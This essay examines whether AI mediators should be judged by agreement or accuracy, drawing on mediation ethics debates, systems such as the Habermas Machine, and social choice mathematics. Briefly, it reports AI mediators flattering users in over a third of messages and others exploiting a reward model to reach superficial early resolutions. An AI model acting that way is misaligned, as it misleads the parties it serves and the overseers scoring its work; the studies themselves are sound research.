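# Should AI Mediators Aim for Agreement or Accuracy?

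## What mediators do, and what agreement and accuracy mean

Mediation is help with a dispute from a third party who has no power to decide it. Neighbours, divorcing couples, companies and governments use it, often because it is quicker and cheaper than going to court. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of the mediator's work. They draft statements for divided groups, interrupt arguments between buyers and sellers, and coach people before difficult talks. Developers mostly train or judge these systems by whether people agree at the end, or by how much people approve of what they read. Neither measure shows whether the mediator got the facts right or described each side's views fairly, and a system can do well on agreement but badly on accuracy, or the reverse.

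The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a 2018 United Nations treaty on enforcing commercial settlements, defines the mediator as someone "lacking the authority to impose a solution". In a United Nations lecture on the treaty, Morris-Sharma contrasts this with arbitration, in which a third party imposes a decision. A judge also imposes a decision, backed by the state, and that decision is wrong if the judge gets the facts wrong. A mediator's mistake does harm indirectly, by affecting what the parties sign.

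Mediators still have influence, and they differ in how openly they use it. In facilitative mediation, the mediator guides the talk but offers no view on the merits. In evaluative mediation, the mediator assesses the claims or proposes terms. *A Mediator's Style Can Make a Difference*, from the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, gives the example of predicting how a court might rule. Many mediators do some of each. The *Notes on Mediation* from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) allow both approaches, since the mediator may recommend terms if the parties ask. According to the notes, the process should also produce a solid understanding of the key facts, and better understanding is a gain even when the talks end without agreement.

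Much of mediation happens in caucus, a private exchange between the mediator and one party, where the party can admit a weak point or name a bottom line that it would hide from the other side. UNCITRAL considers these meetings useful if the mediator discloses that they are happening and does not pass on what a party has asked to keep confidential. But neither party hears what the mediator tells the other, so each has to trust the mediator's account. UNCITRAL adds that fair treatment does not mean equal treatment, because one party may need more of the mediator's time. Unequal attention is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, whether the mediator is a person or a program.

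### Three jobs for AI

One job of an AI mediator is to write a group statement, a text meant to express what the whole group could accept. People type in their opinions, the system drafts candidate statements, and the group ranks and criticises them so that the system can revise. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It chooses among its drafts with a reward model, which is trained to predict how people will rate a text, and a social choice rule, a method such as a voting system for turning individual rankings into one choice. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, the 2024 paper that introduced the system, describes its aim as "maximizing group approval ratings". Success at this job is usually measured by endorsement, a participant's rating of how far they agree with a statement.

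The people in such a group never need to speak to each other. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who made the Habermas Machine, call this arrangement a form of caucus. They acknowledge that participants may be more candid when nobody is watching, but lose the chance to build trust and empathy face to face.

Another job is intervening in live talks, where the system must judge when to speak as well as what to say. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, built such a mediator for a staged dispute between an online seller and a buyer who thinks the wrong basketball jersey arrived. A small language model rates from one to ten whether a mediator is needed, and any score above seven prompts a larger model to write a message. Reasons to step in include insults, deadlock, misunderstanding,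 impossible demands and a direct request for help. The model's instructions are to be neutral and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement".

The dispute is factual, since either the seller sent the wrong jersey or the buyer misread the listing. But each side's points depend only on the refund, the two hostile reviews and the apologies. Human mediators in the same experiment earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties made a deal, with more for a deal that served both sides well, and no bonus if either party walked away. The bonus did not depend on finding out what the listing said. This is a reasonable way to study deal-making, and it also shows how easily scoring can leave out accuracy.

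Some live systems instead manage the discussion itself. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) mentions group-chat agents that keep time and prompt the members who have contributed least. Such an agent may change the outcome by changing who speaks, even if it brings no one closer to agreement. Steering is a mediator's effect on what a group decides, whether or not the group agrees more.

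The remaining job is preparing one party in private before the parties meet. Human mediators often skip this step. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversation before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. The paper's system chats with one person who is about to negotiate with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. One module estimates what the user cares about, another writes the replies, a third checks each reply before the user sees it, and a fourth writes a summary for a human mediator. Because the system has no information about what the other roommates want, it cannot find trades that depend on their preferences. Bergen and Kraus also warn that the summary may misrepresent the user's interests.

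Bergen and Kraus compared an AI mediator with professional mediators in a study of 38 students. The AI estimated what people cared about with 36% less error, but it also affirmed its users in 36.6% of messages, against 18.9% for the humans. This tendency of a model to affirm the person it is talking to is called sycophancy, and it is a particular problem in a mediator. Students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human rated them less important (down 0.36). The groups were small and nobody went on to negotiate, so this is weak evidence of entrenchment and doesn't show that it would have prevented a deal. After they rewrote the prompts to demand more challenge, the AI affirmed 22 new students in 16.8% of messages, which suggests that much of the flattery came from the original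 instructions.

It is unclear whether a chatbot is the right tool for this job. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports an experiment with 267 people on Trucey, an AI coach for workplace negotiations. A plain handbook scored higher than both AI versions on usability and on how empowered people felt.

### Agreement and two kinds of accuracy

An invented dispute shows the difference between agreement and accuracy. A council has put a cycle lane on a shopping street. A shopkeeper says the lane cut footfall, the number of people walking by, by 30%, and a cycling group says 5%. An automatic counter on the street recorded a fall of 12%. Suppose the counter works properly and nothing else on the street changed, so 12% is the true effect. The shopkeeper also wants the lane removed, while the cycling group wants it to stay.

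Agreement means that the parties accept the same terms or the same statement. A mediator who aims at agreement might propose: "The lane has affected the street, and the street should work for everyone." Both sides could sign that because it commits them to no number or plan. Or the mediator might split the difference and suggest 17.5%. The parties might accept because they are tired, even though neither believes the figure and it doesn't match the counter's reading. If the council, which took no part in the mediation, then gave the shops rent relief in proportion to lost footfall, it would pay almost 50% more than the true figure warrants.

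Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" in a sense taken from linguistics, to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. They also say that the original Habermas Machine was deliberately designed to combine opinions fairly without considering their substance. If statements were scored only on endorsement, a popular figure of 17.5% would score higher than an unpopular figure of 12%.

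Factual accuracy means that what the mediator says about the world is true. Here the mediator says, "The counter shows a fall of 12%." Neither side will like hearing this, but it damages the shopkeeper's case more, because the shopkeeper is off by 18 percentage points and the cycling group by 7. An accurate mediator can therefore look partial, which is one reason facilitative mediators prefer to let the parties find out such facts for themselves.

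Faithfulness means that what the mediator says about a party's view matches what that party holds. "The shopkeeper believes that footfall is down by 30%, and the cycling group believes that it is down by 5%" is a faithful report, though both beliefs are false. Suppose instead that the mediator, hoping to calm things down, tells the cycling group in caucus that the shopkeeper has noticed "a drop of about 12%". That figure is correct for the street, but the report is unfaithful because the shopkeeper believes the drop is 30%.

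Human mediators already do both kinds of work. Cho and colleagues point to an earlier catalogue of 30 types of mediator statements, which lists fact-checking and restating positions separately. American legal ethics similarly distinguishes between reporting a party's claim and endorsing it. *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) explains an October 2025 opinion of the American Bar Association with the example of a party who says in caucus that $100,000 is its last and best offer. The mediator may tell the other side that the party says so, because this attributes the claim to the party, but may not present the claim as true if the mediator knows the party would pay more. How much more than this a mediator owes the parties has long been disputed.

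### Disputes that no fact can settle

Even if everyone accepts the counter's figure, a 12% fall does not settle whether the cycle lane should stay, because the parties still want different things. Part of the remaining dispute is over interests, or who gets what. Suppose the shopkeeper most needs somewhere for the delivery van to stop, and the cycling group cares most about the rush hours. Letting vans load in the lane between ten and noon would then give each side what it values most with little loss to the other. Negotiation researchers use the term "joint gains" for the total value that both parties get from a deal, which can grow when each gives up what it values less.

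People often miss such trades. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of negotiators reached their own deal, and then a confidential AI go-between proposed a better one. Its proposals kept the same price in 73 of 75 pairs and added other terms, such as when and how to pay, that the pairs had rarely thought to include. Both sides accepted in 86.7% of pairs. Aiming for agreement did not compromise accuracy in these cases, because the parties were not disputing a fact. Faithfulness still mattered, since the mediator on the shopping street would have proposed the wrong trade if it had misread which hours the cycling group cared about.

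A dispute over values is harder. The cycling group may hold that no amount of trade justifies a risk to a child on a bicycle, and the shopkeeper may hold that a council has no right to risk people's livelihoods. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, a Leiden doctoral thesis, Illes (2021) defines value conflicts as disagreements on an issue with no distinct correct answer, and argues that compromise often fails to resolve them. An employer can settle with an overworked employee by raising her pay, but offering a Muslim employee more money to take off her hijab at work is likely to cause outrage. Illes cites a 1996 study in which mediation succeeded in 70% of disputes over resources and about 50% of disputes over ideology.

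Real disputes mix these kinds. Daniel Druckman argued in 1973, with support from experiments, that differing values intensify conflicts over interests, so a quarrel about a loading bay can become far more bitter than the practical stakes would explain. Mediators can also change how people see a dispute by describing it differently. In research that Illes reviews, people saw more common ground when experimenters framed the same disagreement as one about resources instead of values. A mediator who talks about delivery hours and leaves out principles may well help the street reach agreement. But a cycling group that sees the dispute as entirely about principle could fairly complain that the mediator had stopped representing its view.

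A mediator can sometimes achieve both agreement and accuracy. If both sides trust the counter, 12% is both the true figure and the agreed one. Agreement also need not cover every point. Tessler and colleagues count a statement that records where a group agrees and where it does not as one form of common ground. For the shopping street, such a statement might read: "The counter shows a 12% fall. The shopkeeper thinks the real loss is larger. Both sides accept loading from ten to noon, but they disagree about whether the lane should be permanent." Every sentence is true, and both sides could recognise their views in the statement and sign it.

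The conflict begins when one side refuses to sign anything that includes the 12% figure. The mediator can keep the figure and risk an impasse, or drop it and get the signatures. Dropping it has respectable precedent. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists mediation strategies drawn largely from Chinese practitioners' manuals, including "strategic ambiguity", with the example of telling a young husband that there is no need to dwell on who is right or wrong. This is poor advice for a council working out rent relief, though it may be good advice for a marriage.

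The same researchers tested AI mediators on disputes reconstructed from 972 published cases, with language models playing the parties. Some mediators reached what the researchers call a short-cut resolution, a superficial agreement that leaves some of the parties' claims unaddressed. The researchers attribute this to the mediators exploiting the reward model, which scored whether the dispute was resolved, to finish early. They illustrate the pattern with a pair of dialogues but do not count how often it occurs.

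Rewarding a mediator for agreement or approval creates two risks. The first is bland compromise, in which the mediator finds wording so empty that everyone accepts it and nothing is settled. The second is favouring the more active party, in which the result leans towards whoever supplied the most or the best-written material. This might happen if the cycling group sent in ten polished pages and the shopkeeper sent two lines.

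## The arguments over what a mediator owes the parties

In 1981, Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Joseph Stulberg, a lawyer and mediator, argued in the *Vermont Law Review* over whether a mediator should be held responsible for a bad agreement that both sides like. They were writing about environmental mediation in the United States, then a new practice, in which independent mediators helped settle disputes over dams, power stations and water supplies.

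### The 1981 exchange

Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, began by contrasting labour and environmental mediation. If a union and an employer are pleased with their deal and the deal holds, people presume the mediator did a good job. That test suits labour disputes because the law settles who represents whom and the same two sides will bargain again in a few years. In an environmental dispute, it is often unclear who the parties are, the bargaining usually happens once, and the damage may be permanent. Two sides can be pleased with an agreement that harms their neighbours or people not yet born.

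Susskind illustrated this with three settlements. At Brayton Point, a Massachusetts power station, the negotiators worked out how to switch from oil to coal with little environmental damage, but they never seriously considered staying with oil. Near Denver, a congressman named Wirth mediated a fight over a water project and brought in local environmental groups only after the main parties had agreed on the basics. Water users had no chance to choose a representative. Near Seattle, a deal over a dam on the Snoqualmie river included land controls that would push development elsewhere. The cases are good evidence that the mediators paid little attention to outsiders, but weaker evidence of harm, because Susskind was mostly forecasting what the settlements would do.

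He concluded that environmental mediators should accept responsibility for ensuring that someone represents and protects absent interests, that agreements are as fair and stable as possible, and that those agreements set good precedents. He also thought the parties could not judge by themselves whether they had found all the joint gains, so a neutral observer had to be convinced too. To make mediators accountable, he preferred to attach them to courts or public agencies. He accepted that a mediator with these duties might lose the trust of the active parties.

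Susskind asked less of mediators on disputed facts. Developers and environmentalists each suspected that the regulators' experts favoured the other side, so he wanted mediation to produce technical analyses that both could trust. He suggested that judges might insist on joint fact-finding before anyone could formally challenge an agency's decision. In the cycle lane dispute, the shopkeeper and the cycling group would agree on how to count pedestrians before anyone knew the count, so the mediator would never have to rule on who was right.

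Stulberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that the duties Susskind proposed for mediators would destroy what makes mediation work. Parties tell a mediator things that they hide from their opponents, such as their real priorities and disagreements on their own side. He argued that they do this because the mediator keeps confidences, has no stake in the outcome and has no power to insist on one. If the mediator also has a duty to prevent certain outcomes, each party must calculate what to reveal.

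Stulberg added that the duties were impossible to carry out, because a mediator does not know what absent people would have said or which trades they would have made. Guaranteeing the best possible deal would mean projecting jobs, tax revenue and population under every alternative. He also argued that no one had given the mediator the authority to do this, and called it an invitation "to permit philosopher-kings to participate in the affairs of the citizenry".

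The claim about trust is empirical, and Stulberg offered no data for it. The Denver case is some evidence against it, since Wirth had publicly backed one party's position before intervening, and the parties still reached a deal. Stulberg accepted that the intervention seemed to have worked, but suspected that the parties might have held information back from Wirth. If so, a partisan mediator may still get an agreement but miss a better one. This is hard to check because outsiders can't observe possible trades that wary parties never mention.

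The feasibility objection applies to a duty to secure the best outcome, but not to a duty to raise a neglected issue. Susskind's article can be read as supporting either duty, because he wrote in one place of "ensuring" that absent interests are protected and in another only that mediators "ought to be concerned" about them.

Stulberg also considered a mediator who announces at the start that she will quit, and perhaps criticise the parties in public, if their deal harms outsiders. He saw nothing wrong with this if the parties agreed to it, but thought it closer to hiring an expert than to mediation. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call mediation, though the label still matters to people deciding whether to confide in someone.

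Stulberg would also allow a mediator to quit. Suppose a union and an employer agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. Stulberg would have the mediator press them on whether it is lawful, whether their own members would accept it and whether it serves their interests. If they persist, the mediator may withdraw as a "moral agent", acting as a private person rather than as a mediator. But parties who know that their mediator might leave on moral grounds have a reason to watch what they say, so Stulberg's position has some of the same problem he found in Susskind's.

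### People who are affected but absent

Stulberg denied that environmental disputes were special. He wrote that a wage settlement might hold back public transport and so add to air pollution, yet nobody lets a labour mediator block the settlement. One could equally conclude that labour mediators owe outsiders more than they now give.

Stulberg later made a better argument in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (2012), where he compared a strike on the Paris Metro with the 2011 lockout in American professional basketball. In Paris, a mediator might quickly ask whether passengers and local businesses should join the talks. The basketball lockout also cost local businesses and governments money, but American labour law limits the bargaining to the employers and the players' representatives. Legislators had already decided who counted as a party, and a mediator who invited others would be overruling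 them. This argument is much weaker where no law has settled the matter. On the shopping street, the absent council would overpay if the two sides split the difference at 17.5%.

By 2011 Susskind and Stulberg were closer than their articles suggest. In a panel discussion published in *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012), Susskind said that a mediator cannot speak for an absent group but can ask whether someone is missing, or offer to show that group a draft. Stulberg pressed him on the case of divorcing parents whose 14-year-old does not want to take part. Susskind said he would suggest an independent guardian to represent the child, but if both parents refused, he could insist only by leaving the mediation.

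They still disagreed about what makes an outcome good. Susskind wanted it to be fair, efficient, stable and wise, and said an outcome is probably as wise as it could be if the parties used the information available to them. Stulberg rejected wisdom because he saw it as a standard brought in from outside the process. But his own conditions for a just mediation require that the people deciding have adequate information. If wisdom means only that the parties used the information available to them, Stulberg should have little trouble accepting it. Both men would then have grounds to object to a settlement at 17.5% that nobody had checked against the pedestrian counter.

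Bernard Mayer, a mediator on the same panel, thought both were wrong. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* (2012), he argued that mediators lack the power to guarantee fair outcomes and cannot be fully neutral. A mediator who stops one party from dominating helps the weaker side, but staying passive can help the stronger one. A mediator who likes one party may also overcompensate by treating it worse. Mayer saw neutrality as something to aim for, but put more weight on how courts and agencies design the process. For example, a court that allows 45 minutes for a divorce makes fairness difficult before mediation begins.

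### Riskin's grid and the case against evaluation

In the 1990s the argument turned to whether mediators should give opinions at all. Riskin's *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996) offered a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help people choose among them. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative, and the other from a narrow definition of the problem to a broad one. The table applies the grid to the shopping street.

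| | Facilitative | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Helps the two sides discuss how much trade the shop lost | Estimates the loss, or predicts how the council would decide a claim for rent relief |
| **Broad** | Asks each side what it needs from the street | Recommends a plan for the whole street |

In *Mapping Mediation*, the law professors Kovach and Love (1998) argued that an evaluation by a neutral should not be called mediation, because a party who has agreed to mediation has not agreed to be judged. They accepted that many mediators predict what a court would do, and that mixed processes can be useful. Love (1997) had already warned that parties who expect a verdict will argue for the mediator's approval instead of working on the problem, and that mediation has too few protections against a mediator's mistaken opinion. The lack of protections matters most for accuracy, because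 in caucus the side that would spot the mistake is not in the room.

Stulberg raised a different objection in 2012, using the example of a tenant who withholds two months' rent because the landlord painted her walls white instead of the promised dark blue. In most American jurisdictions this is no defence. The mediator tells the tenant so and moves straight to a payment plan. Stulberg called this mediator impartial, because she would say the same to any tenant in that position, but not neutral, because she has decided how the dispute should end. The mediator also misses other deals. For example, the landlord might forgive the rent and let the tenant repaint if the tenant pays to change the colour back before the lease ends.

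In his view, the parties may argue from the law, and the mediator may ask why they think it should not apply, but it need not decide the outcome. The mediator in his example was therefore wrong to treat "the law gives you no defence" as if it settled whether the party should pay.

Defenders of evaluation reply that parties ask for it. Stulberg found that reply unpersuasive and often self-serving, though he called some defences thoughtful. A stronger reply is that a mediator who never mentions a right leaves the advantage with whoever already knows about it. In a passage read out at the 2011 panel, the law professor Ellen Waldman recalled earlier critics who feared that mediation's neglect of legal norms would deny women and minorities the benefits of new civil rights laws. These concerns are a good reason for someone to inform the weaker party, but they do not show that it must be the mediator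 if a lawyer or an independent expert is available.

In *Decisionmaking in Mediation*, Riskin (2003) revised the grid by replacing "facilitative" and "evaluative" with "elicitive" and "directive", which describe how far the mediator draws solutions out of the parties or pushes them towards one. He also proposed a larger system for describing how much each participant influences decisions about the substance, about the procedure, and about how to choose the procedure. This system covers influence that the old labels left out. For instance, a mediator who offers no opinion on the merits can still influence the parties by taking easy issues first, an approach Stulberg described in 1981. Each small agreement then gives the parties more to lose by walking away later.

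Mediators still use the old labels. A writer on the Kluwer Mediation Blog observes that they rarely mean "evaluative" as a compliment, and mentions a colleague who was asked for evaluative mediation and wondered whether that was OK.

Under the usual definition, any mediator who proposes terms is evaluative, including the confidential AI go-between that offered better deals to pairs of negotiators. Stulberg, however, allowed a neutral mediator to suggest ideas, and objected only to one who pushes the parties towards the answer she thinks is right. By his standard, a program that offers a trade and accepts a refusal could be neutral, though it would still steer the parties by choosing which trade to offer.

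### What the Model Standards require

The main American code of ethics for mediators is the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three professional bodies adopted in its current form in 2005. It has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it. The code makes self-determination the basis of mediation and defines it as a voluntary decision in which each party makes "free and informed choices". It also states that a mediator cannot personally ensure that the parties choose this way but should, where appropriate, tell them that other professionals could help them choose.

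A mediator may not undermine the parties' self-determination in order to raise settlement rates. This rule is a reason not to judge any mediator, human or machine, on agreements alone.

The code defines impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias and prejudice. Stulberg regretted that it does not also require neutrality about the outcome. The code also omits Susskind's broader duties. At a public meeting in 2004, the law professor Michael Moffitt urged the drafters to replace "fairness" with "procedural fairness" in the section on the quality of the process, and they did.

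Under the code, mediators must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact, and they may give information that their training or experience qualifies them to give. The code creates no general duty to correct a party's false belief.

### Testing a belief without ruling on it

Many mediators seek a middle position called reality testing, in which they question a party's beliefs but leave the judgement to the party. Stulberg called this being an "agent of reality". In his example, a union wants five more days of holiday a year. The mediator points out in caucus that 21 of its 33 members already have 33 days off and that the employer wants time back, so the employer will concede very little. The union would have a better chance if it asked for the day after Thanksgiving off and made up the hours later. Stulberg stressed that the mediator has not called the demand wrong, only unlikely to succeed.

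The distinction is less clear than he suggested. His mediator also tells the employer that the make-up hours "might be far more productive" than work done straight after a holiday, which is an opinion on the merits. And the union cannot check the mediator's forecast of what the employer will accept. A mediator who exaggerated the employer's resistance might win the same concession, so reality testing depends on the mediator reporting the employer's position accurately.

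Stulberg asked mediators to carry messages faithfully. If an angry neighbour demands that the "young hoodlum" next door not play his stereo between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., the mediator proposes that the youth may play it from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., which keeps the same hours but removes the anger. In a less comfortable example, a party wants to drop a demand without revealing its internal divisions. The mediator pleads in front of everyone for the demand to be dropped, and the party gives way without losing face. The mediator may have said nothing false, but the other side now has the wrong idea of why the party dropped the demand.

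In the shopping street dispute, the mediator could ask the shopkeeper how he arrived at a 30% fall in footfall, show him the counter's reading of 12%, warn him that the council will probably believe the counter, or tell him flatly that he is wrong. All four put pressure on him, though only the last is a ruling. In fairness, she should question the cycling group's 5% just as closely.

A bigger problem is that a mediator who aims for agreement has a reason to test beliefs that block a deal, but much less reason to test those that help one along. She asks hard questions about the shopkeeper's 30% because it is an obstacle, but she may ask none about a compromise of 17.5%, though it is also false. A mediator who cared about accuracy would test that figure just before the parties signed. Stulberg's mediator does ask whether outsiders could block the deal, which might catch an error that the council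 would notice, but not one that it missed.

### Consent based on a false belief

Stulberg gives the example of a tenant who settles for the return of her deposit without knowing that the law entitles her to three times the sum. If the deposit was $1,000, she has unknowingly given up $2,000. Even if nobody pressured her and she goes home happy, this is not self-determination by the Model Standards' definition, because her choice was not informed. Another tenant might know she is entitled to $3,000 and still choose to take $1,000 today to avoid going to court, which would be an informed choice.

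If ignorance always invalidated consent, hardly any settlement would stand, because people often settle when finding out the truth would cost too much. A tenant who knows she has not checked the law, and would rather not pay a lawyer to do it, is making a reasonable decision. Her consent is much more doubtful if she is confident of something false and would have refused the deal if she had known the truth. The source of the error also matters. Contract law treats a party who was misled more generously than one who made her own mistake, and a mediator who causes a false belief has done something worse than one who fails to correct it.

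Stulberg's defence of neutrality works only if this problem can be solved. He borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, which holds that when there is no separate standard for the right result, a fair procedure makes any result it produces fair. Stulberg listed six conditions for mediation to work this way, including that people can choose freely and that the terms could in principle be made public. Another is that people have some way to get adequate information, though he granted that no process can make them fully informed. Lawyers can supply that information when both sides have them, but a mediator may be the only source for the tenant who has no lawyer. If that mediator stays silent, Stulberg's condition is not met.

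The mediator could ask the tenant whether she has looked up the rules on deposits, or suspend the session so that she can get advice. Either step might cost the landlord $2,000, so its effects are not neutral. But the mediator can still be neutral about the outcome in Stulberg's sense, if willing to accept the tenant's decision to take the $1,000 anyway.

Confidentiality makes this harder. Suppose the shopkeeper privately admits to the mediator that his records match the counter's 12%, while the cycling group, which distrusts the counter, is about to accept 17.5%. The mediator has promised not to repeat his admission. She can urge him to disclose the records, suggest that the cycling group ask for them, or withdraw without explaining why. If he refuses and the group doesn't ask, she must either withdraw or let it agree to a figure she knows is false.

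## What formal theory says about aiming at approval or at truth

Social choice theory studies mathematically how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The related field of judgment aggregation studies how to combine many people's beliefs about a fact. Developers of AI mediators borrow rules from both fields, but a rule that selects what a group prefers has no particular tendency to select what is true.

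### Choosing the statement people like best

The utilitarian rule picks the statement with the highest total endorsement. The Rawlsian rule, named after John Rawls, picks the statement with the highest minimum endorsement. Suppose the mediator on the shopping street has three drafts, and each side rates them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Draft | Shopkeeper | Cycling group | Sum | Lowest |
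|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The counter shows a 12% fall" | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| "Both sides raise real concerns" | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| "Footfall fell and shops deserve help" | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks the draft about helping shops, because the shopkeeper loves it and the cycling group doesn't mind. The Rawlsian rule picks the draft about real concerns. Both rules rank the draft with the counter's reading last, but a mediator aiming for accuracy would pick it, because it is the only draft from which the council would learn how far footfall fell.

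Combining the scores differently would not help. Both sides prefer the draft about real concerns to the counter's reading, so any rule that respects a unanimous preference must reject the reading. The mediator has to ensure accuracy by some means other than the scores. For example, before anyone votes, it could discard every draft that omits the figure.

The utilitarian and Rawlsian rules are the two ends of a scale. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier DeepMind system for writing group statements. Its formula has one adjustable number, the degree of aversion to inequality. At zero, the formula gives the plain average, which picks the same draft as the sum. As the number rises, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. In the shopping street example, the winner changes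 from the helping-shops draft to the real-concerns draft when the number reaches about 2.5.

Bakker and colleagues compared different settings on real groups and found no reliable difference in either average or lowest agreement. Their system chose among 16 drafts written from the same opinions, so different settings may often have picked similar texts. The choice of rule matters more when drafts differ as much as the three in the table.

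The formula also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's. If the shopkeeper often gives 7s and the cycling group never gives more than 5, the sum will favour the shopkeeper. Rankings, which the Habermas Machine uses in its voting step, avoid this assumption but don't record how strongly people feel. In the shopping street example, rankings alone produce a tie because each side puts a different draft first.

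### Why approval can reward vagueness

A definite claim gives every reader something to reject, and leaving it out usually does little harm. Under the Rawlsian rule, one reader's objection can be enough to get a draft rejected, so bland wording is safer.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give a small example in which two people must jointly choose two statements. Each person has a specific statement that is worth 3 points to them and nothing to the other. Two less specific statements are each worth 2 points to both people. If satisfaction adds up across statements, the less specific pair gives each person 4 points and the specific pair only 3, so a rule that adds points this way will choose two statements that nobody likes best. Fish and colleagues warn that such rules would produce "vague, inoffensive statements" that reveal little about what people think.

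Some designers now measure usefulness separately from support. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus. Under its scoring guide, "the wage should be fair" deserves a low quality score even though it may win high support. *Habermolt* (2026) compares the statements produced by ten ways of combining opinions, looking at how representative and how actionable they are.

The best direct test did not confirm the plausible argument that vagueness wins support. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected vaguer statements to attract broader support. They measured vagueness by listing concrete cases and asking language models playing different people whether a statement permitted each one. If *x* is the share who think it does, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees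 and 1 when they split evenly. A statement's score is the average disagreement over all the cases. For example, readers might split evenly on whether "the street should work for everyone" lets a van park in the cycle lane at eleven, but they would all agree that "vans may load from ten to noon" does.

They applied this measure to four public discussions on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. Each discussion had two opposed camps, and they scored a statement by its approval rate in the camp that approved of it less, which is the Rawlsian rule applied to groups. Vaguer statements did not reliably score higher in any of the four discussions.

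They also looked at statements the Habermas Machine wrote for British groups. The vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while disagreement hardly changed. If that pattern holds generally, vagueness would lower a statement's score under the utilitarian rule but barely affect it under the Rawlsian rule.

Dong and colleagues checked the simulated readers against human readers in only one domain, a set of 20 university speech policies, and the two matched only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.48). The Habermas Machine had also filtered its drafts for predicted approval before anyone saw them, so the most divisive specific drafts may be missing from the data. The results still count against the idea that vagueness is an easy way to win over opponents. A concrete trade, such as letting vans load from ten to noon, might win them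 over better than either an unwelcome fact or a platitude.

### When splitting the difference helps

Compromise can also make a group more accurate. The shopkeeper's 30% is 18 points too high, and the cycling group's 5% is 7 points too low. The squared errors are 324 and 49, which average 186.5. The midpoint, 17.5%, is 5.5 points too high, which gives a squared error of 30.25.

The difference between 186.5 and 30.25 is 156.25, which is exactly the variance of the two estimates. Each lies 12.5 points from the midpoint, and 12.5 squared is 156.25. The same equation holds for any set of estimates:

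*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance*

By this measure, the average of the parties' estimates is never less accurate than the parties are on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. But it can be less accurate than the better-informed party's estimate. If the true figure had been 6%, the midpoint would have been off by 11.5 points and the cycling group by only 1.

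Averaging works because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel out, so it helps much less when the errors are in the same direction. If both sides had relied on a survey from an unusually wet week, the cycling group might have said 20% instead of 5%. The midpoint would then be 25%, which is further from the true 12% than the group's own estimate, and no compromise between 20% and 30% could come closer than 8 points. Opposed interests often push the two sides' errors in opposite directions, which favours splitting the difference, but the errors may not be of similar size.

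Larger groups can do much better. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes how the statistician Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at an English fair. The median, the middle guess when all are listed in order, was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

The classic explanation for such successes is the Condorcet jury theorem, from the 18th century. It applies to yes-or-no questions with a right answer, and it assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that votes are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the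 time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Dietrich and List prove a version for numerical estimates. If each person is more likely than not to avoid guessing too low, and also more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, the median becomes more accurate as the group grows. They call the basic assumptions very unrealistic, because people talk to each other, share evidence and live in the same conditions. If shared conditions sometimes mislead everyone but more often help, larger groups are still more accurate, but they never approach certainty.

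An AI mediator can be a shared cause of error. If it gives 101 participants the same mistaken summary of the traffic data, their combined vote may be little more reliable than one person's. If errors are known to skew in one direction, a rule can correct for this by choosing a value above or below the median. But a mediator that does this has already judged which side is exaggerating.

The theorem also does not cover endorsement. It assumes that people vote for what they believe is true, whereas a rating from 1 to 7 may show what they would be happy to sign. A large majority for "shops deserve help" is therefore not evidence about footfall.

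### Who sends the most, and who exaggerates

So far each side has counted once. Suppose instead that the shopkeeper sends eight messages repeating his 30% and the cycling group sends two repeating its 5%. A mediator who averages by message gets 25%, because the shopkeeper now has four times the weight, even though he has added no evidence. A language model summarising many messages could make the same mistake without calculating an average, and later tests of AI output measure whether this happens.

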